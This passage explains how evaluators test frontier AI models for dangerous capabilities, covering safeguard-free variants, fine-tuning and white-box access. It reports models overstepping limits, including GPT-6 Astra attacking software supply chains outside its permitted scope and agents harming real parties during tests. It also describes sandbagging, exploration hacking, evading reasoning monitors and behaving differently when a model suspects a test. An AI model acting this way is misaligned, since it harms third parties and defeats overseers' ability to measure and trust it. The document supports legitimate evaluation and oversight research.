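Bowen and colleagues tried the scheme on four models from 2024. They had no helpful-only versions, so they estimated ability with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions mild enough that the released models almost never refused them. To measure refusals, they had a model rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter rated unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. GPT-4o complied with about half of the unsafe requests, and the other three models with 10–15%, only four to six requests each.

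If 60% on the chemistry questions counts as dangerous, GPT-4o should not have been released without stronger safeguards, o1 was fit for release only through an API, and the other two might have been safe even with public weights. If the threshold is 80%, all four might have been fit for release. The paper presents these verdicts as illustrations. They depend heavily on the threshold, which the scheme does not set.

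The top row of the scheme also has a weakness, which the paper acknowledges. "No dangerous capability found" is a claim that the model cannot do something dangerous, but test scores give only a lower bound on ability. The measured compliance rate is a lower bound too, because attackers keep finding new ways past safeguards. Unless the tests are faulty, a model may therefore belong in a worse box than its results suggest, but not in a better one.

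One objection is that building a helpful-only model just for reporting gives thieves something new to steal. Bowen and colleagues answer that strict security and restricted access can contain this risk. They propose that developers, at a minimum, state publicly whether a model crossed each threshold and give government testers the detailed results and the safeguard-free model. A European code of practice now similarly asks developers to offer evaluators versions with the fewest mitigations.

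The paper also found that developers' terms for such variants were unreliable. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models without saying how often they still refused. Meta described some tests of its Llama 3 models as "without guardrails", but the models in those tests kept refusing. Bowen and colleagues propose that, at minimum, a safeguard-free model should comply with every request it is able to fulfil.

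### What the government institutes have received

When Bowen and colleagues surveyed the field in early 2025, outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), mostly examined released models with safeguards in place. AISI's access has since grown. In September 2025, it described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration. That year Anthropic gave it less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues, and later a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 to test for misalignment. By summer 2026, AISI was routinely running its cyber tests with the developers' cyber classifiers off, according to an AISI blog post quoted by CyberScoop.

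Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* summarises AISI's April 2026 tests, in which GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of expert-level hacking tasks, Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. A ranking like this compares ability only if all the models were equally free to attempt the tasks. If one developer had left more refusals in place than another, its model would have looked weaker than it was.

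AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then called the US AI Safety Institute, jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release in late 2024. In 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability. They did not need its developer to grant them access because anyone can download the model's weights.

Outsiders often have trouble finding out exactly which variant of a model a developer has provided for testing. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant non-public access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Outsiders then have to work out the variant from the test report, and not every report describes it precisely.

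### GPT-6 Astra with its cyber classifiers off

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's tests of Astra in unusual detail. OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off, and AISI could read the model's full chain of thought. AISI wanted to know what the model would do without being asked, so it needed the model customers would get, with its trained behaviour intact. A helpful-only model is trained differently and might have behaved differently.

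In each scenario, Astra faced a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The instructions listed the systems it was allowed to attack. AISI measured whether Astra would instead attack outsiders, such as the volunteers who maintain open-source software that the target relied on. Attacking a target through the software it depends on is called a supply-chain attack. Other AI models simulated every tool, website and person in the test. AISI generated 100 scenarios and ran each one five times, with each run limited to 200 turns.

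Souly and colleagues report that Astra tried to insert malicious code into an outside project in 29% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6%, and GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios, never did. Some runs hit the turn limit while the model was still stuck on an earlier step, so longer runs might have produced higher rates. The rates do not predict how often this would happen in ordinary use, because AISI wrote the scenarios to draw out the behaviour. AISI also chose ten of the scenarios because Astra had misbehaved most often in them during early testing. Those ten are a tenth of the set, so they could account for at most 10 of Astra's 29 percentage points and cannot explain the whole gap between the models.

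On those ten scenarios, AISI added a sentence to the instructions saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. This reduced complete attacks from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

The main uncertainty is whether Astra believed the situation was real. In its chain of thought, it often questioned this and sometimes said it was attacking because the situation was simulated. But it also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and once argued that a file fingerprint was fake because it had 63 characters, when it had 64. Souly and colleagues suspect that this reason may sometimes have been an excuse, but do not claim to know how much the simulation contributed to the difference between the models. With only public API access, which does not normally include the full chain of thought, AISI could have counted the attacks but would have had little evidence of what Astra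 believed.

OpenAI's own test gave the opposite ranking. The company based it on lessons from the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test. It measured whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would go beyond its permitted targets. OpenAI reports that, without production safeguards, Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. Both organisations had turned the safeguards off, so that choice alone cannot explain the reversal. The scenarios differed, and a model can behave well in one kind of scenario and badly in another. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to say that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

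AISI's next major test measured ability, using a simulated company network called Zero Energy that had strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. In December 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken in on all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

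These results are strong evidence that the two Astra models can break into this network, but weaker evidence that they can break into others. No security team was defending the test network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so they started like an attacker who already had a foothold. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the tests do not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

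Press reports say that the models' safeguards were "disabled" or that the models lacked the public versions' guardrails. Neither phrase makes clear whether the models still had their refusal training. This hardly matters for the Astra models, since they succeeded. It matters more for Sol, which may have failed because it refused some of the steps rather than because it was unable to do them.

### What a safeguard-free test leaves open

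A helpful-only model may be more or less capable than the released one because its training was different. To check this, Bowen and colleagues made helpful-only versions of five Llama models. On the multiple-choice chemistry questions, each version scored within two percentage points of the original. Results on the 39 open-ended questions were less consistent. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 15% to 5%, while one of the two largest models improved from 15% to 23%. These changes are only three or four questions, and the researchers have little confidence in the open-ended scores.

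An evaluator can check for lost ability by giving the released model and the helpful-only model harmless tasks of similar difficulty, which the released model has no reason to refuse. If the helpful-only model does clearly worse, its score on the dangerous tasks probably understates what the released weights could do. The test is much less useful if the ability being tested has no harmless counterpart.

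A helpful-only model may still refuse some questions. One of the Llama versions declined 21% of the 39 open-ended chemistry questions (about eight), down from 64% for the original. Evaluators should count the remaining refusals and report them separately from failures. Removing refusal training also does not rule out sandbagging, which is harder to detect than refusal.

Reading the chain of thought can help here, as it did in AISI's tests of Astra, but it is not conclusive. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade monitoring of their reasoning when testers instructed them to. It saw no sign that they hid their reasoning inside ordinary text, so it suggested that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. This is somewhat reassuring for dangerous capability evaluations, which tend to use long, difficult tasks.

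Finally, a test with the safeguards off cannot show whether the safeguards work. OpenAI responded to the Zero Energy results by saying that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter protections, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. That may be true, but checking it requires attacking the released product, which AISI does separately. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which summarises the first two years of testing, reports that AISI found a way past the protections of every system it tested. The time its testers needed to find a general method of doing this rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next.

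### The added danger of running these variants

A model without safeguards is riskier to run than the released product because an evaluator could misuse it or the model itself might do harm during the test. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only model to carry out a cyberattack. In July 2026, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations during AISI's cyber testing, which allowed internet access and ran with developers' cyber classifiers off.

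AISI has since restricted internet access in its cyber evaluations and added monitoring that can stop a running agent, according to SecurityBrief UK. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI as saying it ran Zero Energy with the internet off.

A model tested offline may score below what it could achieve for a real attacker, who can look up documentation and download tools. Simulating the internet, as AISI did in its supply-chain test, avoids real harm while still giving the model an apparent opportunity to cause it, but the model may detect that the environment is artificial. An offline result is weaker evidence that a model cannot do something than the same result with ordinary tools, so the evaluator should report the restriction alongside the score.

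### Retesting the invented claim

In the invented case, the developer now gives the reproducer a helpful-only model with its classifiers off. The model solves 33 of the same 100 tasks, with a 95% interval of about 25% to 43%. The developer had reported 30. The difference of three tasks is well within chance, and the interval lies below the threshold of 50, so the reproducer has good reason to think the developer reported its result honestly.

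The result also helps explain the invented public API test, in which the model solved 18 of the 40 tasks it attempted and refused the other 60. If the helpful-only model solved the same 18 tasks, it must also have solved 15 of the 60 that the public model refused. That is a success rate of 25% on the refused tasks, compared with 45% on the others. The safeguards had blocked the harder tasks, so 45% would have been too high an estimate for the whole set.

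Although the invented scores of 30 and 33 are close, a true rate of 40% would also fit the reproducer's data. The retest would therefore catch a large misstatement but could easily miss a small one. The reproducer also had to guess at the undisclosed parts of the developer's set-up, so differences between the two set-ups may have cancelled out. For example, the reproducer might have used a better scaffold with a slightly less capable helpful-only model than the developer tested.

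The model may also be able to score above the invented 43% at the top of the interval, because the interval covers only chance variation in this one set-up and not what a better set-up might add. A gain like the one McFadyen and colleagues got on FrontierMath from a larger token budget would raise the invented score to about 45%, close enough to the 50% threshold that sampling error alone could hide a true rate above it. The reproducer can use this variant to test larger budgets, other prompts and better scaffolds, but not to find out what further training on similar tasks would add.

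## Fine-tuning the model to find its limits

A helpful-only model no longer refuses, but it can still score below its ability because nobody has found the best way to prompt it. An external evaluator with permission to fine-tune the model can train it on worked examples of the task and then test it again.

### Why training finds what prompts miss

Language models learn from text of uneven quality, and the prompt influences which quality they reproduce. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated, even though the models were capable of better ones.

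The paper defines a model as exhibiting a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs, and as possessing the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt is reasonable if it does not supply the ability itself. Asking a model to translate French words like a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not. A capability is hidden from an evaluator if the model possesses it but the evaluator does not know a prompt that brings it out.

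Training does not depend on finding that prompt. In the simplest form, supervised fine-tuning, the evaluator supplies a question *x* with a good answer made up of the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on. The training software then adjusts the model's weights to reduce

*L* = −Σₜ log *P*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss, which is small when the model gives the good answer a high probability. Each adjustment makes that answer a little more likely. The model uses the same weights to answer every other question, so the improvement can carry over to tasks outside the training examples. If the model already has the skill, a few examples may be enough to bring it out.

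Fine-tuning adds to the set-ups the evaluator tries, so the best score found can only rise or stay the same. That score is strictly still a lower bound on capability, because somebody else might train the model better, but it is usually a tighter bound than the best score without fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues instead say that fine-tuning gives a more reliable upper bound.

### Four kinds of fine-tuning access

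Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service. For example, customers could fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure without having its weights. The developer can screen the examples that customers upload and keep its safeguards around the resulting model. This works for a company that wants a model to write in its house style, but it works poorly for an external evaluator, because a filter for harmful data is likely to reject the examples relevant to the claim being checked. A small improvement after fine-tuning could then mean either that the model is near its limit or that the filter removed the useful examples.

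Unfiltered fine-tuning on custom data removes that ambiguity. The evaluator chooses the examples and trains the model on them, usually through an interface on the developer's servers. This mainly requires good worked answers, which may not exist for the hardest tasks.

Reinforcement learning replaces the worked answers with a grader. The model attempts a task many times, the grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This helps when evaluators can recognise a good answer but can't write one. It fails if the model never succeeds, because there is no success to reinforce. A model that solves a task once in 10,000 attempts on average has about a 90% chance of failing every time in 1,000 attempts.

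With a custom loss function, the evaluator also rewrites the formula that training minimises. For example, they could add a penalty for changing the model's answers to unrelated questions, to see whether a small, narrow change is enough to bring out an ability.

| Kind of training | What the evaluator supplies | Place in Charnock and colleagues' scheme | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial service with filters | Examples that pass the developer's checks | Outside the access levels | The filter may remove the relevant examples |
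| Unfiltered fine-tuning | Any examples | Grey-box, AL2 | Needs good worked answers |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks and a grader | Not listed separately | Needs the model to succeed sometimes |
| Custom loss function | The training formula itself | White-box, AL3 | Requires the deepest access, which carries the greatest security risk |

### Models with a known hidden ability

Researchers can't easily tell whether an elicitation method works on an ordinary model, because they don't know the model's full ability. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by training models to hide a known ability. Each model answered well when the prompt contained a password and imitated a much weaker model when it did not. The score with the password measured the full ability, and the researchers then tried to recover that score without the password.

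On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains little information. Training on one branch of mathematics also restored performance on the others, and some abilities came back even when the researchers had locked them with a different password.

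The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When a weaker model, Llama 7B, wrote the examples, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often remained well short of their full ability, however many examples they were trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this result weakens a test in which Anthropic trained Claude 3 on answers from an earlier Claude.

Reinforcement learning was less reliable. It recovered most of the hidden coding ability but did worse on mathematics, where the locked model imitated such a poor mathematician that it rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

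*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared several elicitation methods on models of this kind. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), it found that prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden ability, that adding a fixed signal to the model's internal activations could not, and that only fine-tuning worked when the task was writing code. Le and colleagues dispute the finding on activations. By editing activations in a different way, they recovered 94–101% of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions in eleven locked models, matching fine-tuning without changing the weights. Their result gives evaluators a second method but does not change the case for fine-tuning.

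In all these experiments, researchers planted the weakness. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes this developer-induced sandbagging from the model-initiated kind, which would arise from what a model learned in ordinary training. Ability hidden in the second way might be harder to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues found a hint of this when small models trained from scratch with the lock needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that acquired it afterwards.

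### The sandbagging game

The most realistic test so far of what training access adds is the game that Taylor and colleagues ran at the UK AI Security Institute with partners from FAR.AI and Anthropic. In its first phase, described earlier, a blue team of investigators could not reliably identify the two sandbagging models among five that a red team had prepared. Both sandbaggers were password-locked versions of the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Cedar underperformed on a broad range of tasks, and Oak did so only on capture-the-flag hacking exercises. To make false alarms more likely, the red team gave some of the models harmless quirks. Yew, one of the three benign models, was a small model padded with layers that did nothing, so that it looked like a large one.

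The blue team had 160 person-hours without training access and another 80 with it. For each model, it gave its confidence that the model was sandbagging. An answer counted as correct if the confidence was at least 90% for a sandbagging model or at most 50% for a benign one.

| Model | What it was | Confidence without training access | Confidence with training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many kinds of task | 25% | 96% |
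| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking exercises only | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Benign; sometimes switched language | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign; overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Benign; a small model made to look large | 95% | 95% |

Without training access, the blue team got only Oak right. With it, the team got Cedar and Maple right but no longer Oak. Some of the high confidence figures may be tactical, because the rules rewarded confidence of 90% or more.

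In the first phase the blue team relied mostly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. Cedar's mistakes looked like the genuine mistakes of a small model, because the red team had trained it to imitate one, and the blue team concluded that Cedar was the only one of the five models fit to deploy. Prompting also misled the blue team, because some benign models improved more than Cedar did when the instructions changed, and even irrelevant text such as Bible verses could raise a score.

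#### What the probes found

In the first phase, the blue team could also read the models' activations, which it used to build linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a score from a weighted sum of a model's activations. The team trained its probes on activations recorded after telling a model to play either an honest or a dishonest character, then ran them on the capability tests.

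The probes correctly flagged Cedar. Its deception scores were high on many tasks, and analysis after the game showed that they fell when the researchers supplied the password. But the team did not trust the result enough to act on it, because it had no reliable way to tell real alarms from false ones. The probes also reacted to double negatives and repeated answer options, which were quirks of Baobab and Oak unrelated to deception. Maple scored high too, because the team had compared it with too small a set of ordinary conversations, and the effect vanished with a larger set. On Oak the probes did not work at all. The scores did not rise when the team instructed Oak to underperform, so the team rightly ignored them. Following the probes would have led to somewhat better guesses in the first phase.

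#### What one example revealed

In the second phase, the blue team trained four of the five models but had no time to train the fifth, Yew. Each training run used a single transcript of a stronger model solving one task from a test, and the team kept the version that then scored highest on that test. Cedar's scores rose sharply on the tasks where it had been sandbagging, and the team's confidence rose from 25% to 96%.

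Oak went undetected because the team ran out of time. The team never trained a model on a hacking exercise, and training on other tasks left Oak's hacking score unchanged. When Taylor and colleagues trained Oak on one hacking example after the game, its score rose by about 35 percentage points. A single correct demonstration of the task was therefore enough to reveal the hidden ability of every sandbagging model, although the researchers learned this about Oak only once they knew the answer.

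The time limit matters because some real evaluations last less than a week, and fine-tuning is only informative on the tasks the evaluator has time to cover. A model that sandbags on one kind of task may look normal after training on all the others. Cedar's weakness, by contrast, was so broad that training on one worked science question raised its hacking score by 17 points.

Training the models to stop refusing cut refusals to almost nothing, but it improved none of their scores and lowered most of them. Two earlier studies had recovered hidden ability this way, though their training examples were often closer to the tested tasks. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a helpful-only model is performing as well as it can.

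Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. A developer who trains the model on examples from the test itself can measure its ability without deciding whether it was sandbagging. Detection is harder because benign models also improve with this training. Baobab, a benign model, gained 10 points on the science questions, so the team continued to suspect it.

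Ten models, counting those in an easier trial game, and one blue team are too few to estimate how often such methods fail. Password-locked models may also be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags because of goals it picked up in training. The finding that one example is enough therefore applies only to sandbagging that researchers deliberately trained in, though it is a reason for optimism about other kinds.

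### OpenAI's worst-case test of its open models

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make the larger model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who has technical skill, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who cannot build such a model from scratch. The researchers acted as this attacker, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning tools to train one version of the model for biology and another for hacking.

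The training substantially raised the model's scores on several biology benchmarks. Part of the gain came from removing refusals and part from greater ability, especially in using a web browser. The model still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI had placed its o3 model below its "High" risk level. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology benchmarks and lower on the rest. It did about as well as o3 on average across four outside tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit.

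The training improved the model's hacking very little. Scores on professional-level exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. No model succeeded in five simulated networks without hints. Other methods the researchers tried added at most four percentage points. The researchers attribute the small gains to mistakes such as managing time badly or giving up too early, which training on hacking exercises does little to fix.

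The released model never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. On one set of questions about biological threats, however, it scored zero because it always refused. Comparing that model with the fine-tuned one would attribute to training an ability that a helpful-only model already shows. Evaluators should therefore measure the gain from a helpful-only baseline, which Wallace and colleagues reported separately.

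OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach the High level in biology, chemistry or hacking. This is a claim about what the model cannot do even after fine-tuning, so it is much stronger than one based on prompts alone. However, Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their scaffolds simple, so a determined attacker might get more out of the model. Since the weights are public, anyone can repeat the study, but few outsiders have training tools as good as OpenAI's.

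### Teaching a skill or revealing one

If a developer claims that a model cannot do something, and the model can do it after fine-tuning, the developer can object that the evaluator taught it the skill. With enough training, the evaluator is bound to have taught some of the new ability. Greenblatt and colleagues concede that, outside their password-locked models, it is often unclear whether fine-tuning brings out a hidden capability or restores one the model had lost.

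The type of training does not determine whether fine-tuning elicits a capability the model already had or creates a new one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that training elicits a capability when it makes behaviour the model could already reach more likely, and creates one when it widens the range of behaviour the model can reach. Supervised fine-tuning on very good examples can create capabilities, and reinforcement learning sometimes only elicits them. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) formally defines the difference between teaching and elicitation, with proofs and toy models, but evaluators have to rely on controls to test for it in practice.

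In the sandbagging game, one demonstration clearly taught most of the models to play tic-tac-toe almost perfectly. Their opponent always made the same moves, so a model could win by copying the example. Oak's hacking score is more ambiguous. Training raised it by about 35 points, while the password had raised it by only 13. The extra 22 points could be a skill learned from the example, or ability that even the password hadn't unlocked. Picking the best-scoring version of each trained model probably also inflated the gains.

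Keeping the training tasks separate from the test tasks guards against copying. Wallace and colleagues trained on 264 easier hacking exercises, tested on a professional set, and blocked websites that contained the solutions. The tasks also have to differ in content, because two tasks that share a trick are not fully separate.

Another control is to give a weaker model the same training. If the examples teach the skill, the weaker model should improve too, so when only the stronger model improves, it probably already had some of the ability. The blue team ran this control on a small model it knew to be benign. A single example raised that model's score on one group of reasoning tasks by 10 points, which made the team more cautious about gains of that size elsewhere. The control is imperfect because a stronger model may also learn faster from the same examples.

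Evaluators can also vary the training examples to help tell whether fine-tuning taught the model a skill or brought out one it already had. If one or two examples produce a large gain, the model probably already had the skill, unless the test rewards copying. Gains from poor examples are also informative, because examples cannot teach a skill they do not contain. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained their locked models on answers no better than the ones those models already gave, scores still rose slightly on two of four tasks.

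For some threats, it does not matter whether fine-tuning elicited a skill or taught it. An attacker who holds the weights can do both, so the risk depends on whether that attacker could assemble the same training set. Wallace and colleagues note that building some of their biology data probably took more expertise than a novice has, so their result is a generous estimate of what a novice could do. The distinction does matter when judging whether the developer's original test was sound, because a skill the evaluator taught is no evidence that the developer missed anything.

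### Why fine-tuning matters for a closed model

Most customers of a closed model cannot fine-tune it. When a threat is limited to ordinary customers, the fine-tuned model's score mostly shouldn't count, because the fine-tuned set-up lies outside *E*.

However, someone could steal the weights and train the model without the developer's permission. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who could not have built the model but could afford to adapt it, which gives a rough idea of the cost. A developer that uses a low score to justify lighter security is making a claim about what could happen if the weights were stolen, so its test should include training the model.

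A developer may also decide later to publish the model's weights, and it cannot take them back. OpenAI accepts in its gpt-oss model card that testing an open release should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model, including fine-tuning. Results from testing a closed model only with prompts will not justify publishing its weights.

Possible sandbagging matters even if the developer keeps the weights private. A sandbagging model does worse on the test than it would in use, so a customer might get the hidden ability with an ordinary request. Fine-tuning helps the evaluator find out whether a low score is genuine, which is useful even if customers cannot fine-tune the model themselves.

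Fine-tuning can fail to reveal a model's full ability. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built models that resisted reinforcement learning, and found that supervised fine-tuning on correct examples quickly restored the suppressed ability. An evaluator who can only use reinforcement learning should therefore be slower to conclude that a lack of improvement shows the model's limit. Supervised fine-tuning is harder to use on models that reason at length before answering, because examples written by a different model may disrupt their reasoning. For open-ended research tasks, good examples may not exist.

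### The invented claim after training

In the invented case, the developer now lets the reproducer fine-tune the helpful-only model on custom data. The reproducer trains it on solved tasks of the same kind, none of them from the original 100, and runs the test again. The model solves 47 of the 100 tasks, with a 95% interval of about 37% to 57%, up from 33 before training. Both results are invented.

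The developer's threshold of 50 now lies inside the interval, so the result no longer supports the "cannot" claim. It does not establish the "can" claim either, because 47 is below 50 and a true rate of 40% would also fit. The reproducer has not combined the training with a larger token budget, which might raise the score further.

To check whether the training taught the skill, the reproducer trains a weaker model on the same examples. If the weaker model gains 3 points and the stronger one gains 14 (both figures are invented), the examples alone do not seem to explain 11 points of the stronger model's gain. This estimate is rough because there are only 100 tasks. If the four runs are independent, its standard error is up to about 10 points, so chance could account for much of the difference. Comparing the runs task by task would reduce the error, because all of them used the same tasks.

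What the reproducer can say about the developer depends on whether the model already had the ability or learned it from the fine-tuning examples. If the model already had it, the developer's elicitation was too weak, and its hypothetical score of 30 was a poor guide even to what a skilled customer might achieve if the safeguards failed. If the examples taught it, the developer may have measured the model correctly before fine-tuning but claimed too much from the result. In both cases, the developer could still say that the model scored below the threshold without further training, but not that it would stay below the threshold if someone were able to train it.

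## Working with weights and internal states

Fine-tuning through an interface changes a model's weights without showing them to the evaluator. People often use "weight access" for any of three arrangements that go further. The developer can return token probabilities and a few selected activations with each answer. It can let the evaluator read and change any activation and compute any gradient on the developer's servers, which is the de facto white-box access described earlier. Or the evaluator can hold a copy of the weights, as anyone can when the developer has published them (an open-weight model).

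| Arrangement | What it newly allows | What it still rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities and selected activations | Measuring rare outputs without waiting for them to appear; running simple classifiers on the activations supplied | Choosing freely which internal values to see, or changing them |
| Full remote access | Tracing an answer back through the model with gradients; altering activations while the model runs | Keeping the model after the agreement ends |
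| A copy of the weights | All of this on the evaluator's own machines, for as long as they like | Seeing the training data or the developer's test records |

### Measuring rare outputs with token probabilities

An evaluator who sees only text has to wait for a rare output to turn up. If a model gives a particular output with probability *p*, the number of samples needed to estimate *p* with a relative standard error of *ε* is

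*n* = (1 − *p*) / (*p* *ε*²)

If a hypothetical output has a probability of 0.1% and the evaluator accepts a relative error of 20%, *n* is 0.999 / (0.001 × 0.04), or about 25,000 samples.

An evaluator with access to token probabilities can write out an output and calculate how likely the model was to produce it. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Suppose an output has four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. Their product is 0.001. One query gives the figure that previously took 25,000 samples. But the interface has to report the probability of a token the evaluator chooses. Many interfaces list only the few most likely tokens, which may not include one with a 0.1% chance.

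This works for an exact text. A working exploit can take countless forms, and nobody can add up the probabilities of all of them. Models that reason before answering add a further complication, because the probability of the answer depends on the reasoning that came before it. The evaluator can still sample a number of reasoning chains, read off the probability *q* of the answer after each one, and average. The number of chains needed is

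*n* = Var(*q*) / (*p*² *ε*²)

Suppose one chain in ten leaves the model with a 1% chance of giving the answer and the others leave it with none. The overall probability is again 0.1%, the variance of *q* is 0.000009, and 225 chains are enough. If instead one chain in 1,000 leads to the answer with certainty and the rest never do, the variance is the same as for plain sampling, and the evaluator again needs 25,000 chains. Token probabilities save a great deal of work when the model's uncertainty lies in the final step, but none when it lies in the reasoning, as it probably does for long hacking tasks.

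Charnock and colleagues suggest that log-probabilities could partly make up for a short testing period, because evaluators need fewer samples to reach a statistically significant result. Log-probabilities also make multiple-choice tests more informative. Two models that pick the wrong answer both score zero, but log-probabilities can show that one gave the right answer a probability of 40% and the other only 2%.

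An evaluator given selected activations can train a linear probe of the kind used in the sandbagging game. If the developer chooses which activations to supply, it also limits, perhaps unintentionally, what the probe can detect.

### Tracing and changing what happens inside

Full remote access adds gradients and the ability to intervene. Let *h* be the activations at some layer and *δ* a small change to them. The effect on the log-probability of the model's answer *y* to a question *x* is approximately

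Δ log *P*(*y* | *x*) ≈ ∇ₕ log *P*(*y* | *x*) · *δ*

A single backward calculation gives the gradient for every value in *h* at once. Without it, an evaluator would have to alter thousands of internal values one at a time to find which ones an answer depends on. The gradient approximates the effect of a change well only when the change is small, so the evaluator then makes the change and runs the model to check whether the answer changes.

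Interventions of this sort matter most if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the auditing organisation AVERI, calls this evaluation awareness and argues that evaluators should now assume it is always present. The simplest evidence is that several recent models have speculated in their chain of thought that they were being tested. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo also edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. Removing passages in which the model suspected a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary customer cannot edit a model's reasoning, so even this experiment needed more than black-box access.

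A model may suspect that it is being evaluated without saying so in its chain of thought. Anthropic looked for evaluation awareness in the activations of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs of it in 6.5% of cases where the model had not mentioned it, against 0.8% where it had. When the company suppressed the internal representations linked to evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misaligned behaviour became more frequent.

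Apollo Research wants any developer that steers its models internally to let external evaluators do the same, through what it calls a steerable endpoint. It also wants evaluators to receive activations by default whenever there is reason to suspect sandbagging. Apollo would benefit from such a rule, since its business is testing models. The case for equal access is still strong, because if a developer thinks its own results are unreliable until it has suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, an outsider's results without that step are unreliable too. However, these experiments measured how models behave, and none showed that suppressing evaluation awareness raises a score on a dangerous capability evaluation.

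### What tampering predicts about prompts

Deeper access improves a capability test only if it reveals something that prompts miss. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested this on models that once had a known ability. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that correctly answered 70% of the questions on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing would give about 25%. They produced 64 versions of it using eight "unlearning" methods, which train a model to lose its knowledge of one subject and keep the rest, and added one version that another team had published. They then tested all 65 with five techniques that search for better prompts and six that tamper with the model's activations or weights.

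The best version from each of the eight unlearning methods scored between 24% and 32% on the biology test, so the knowledge appeared to be almost gone. The most successful prompts raised those scores to between 27% and 39%. Tampering raised seven of them to between 57% and 71%. The eighth, a model whose fluency had also been badly damaged by unlearning, rose to 36%. An evaluator with only prompts would have wrongly supported a "cannot" claim about most of these models.

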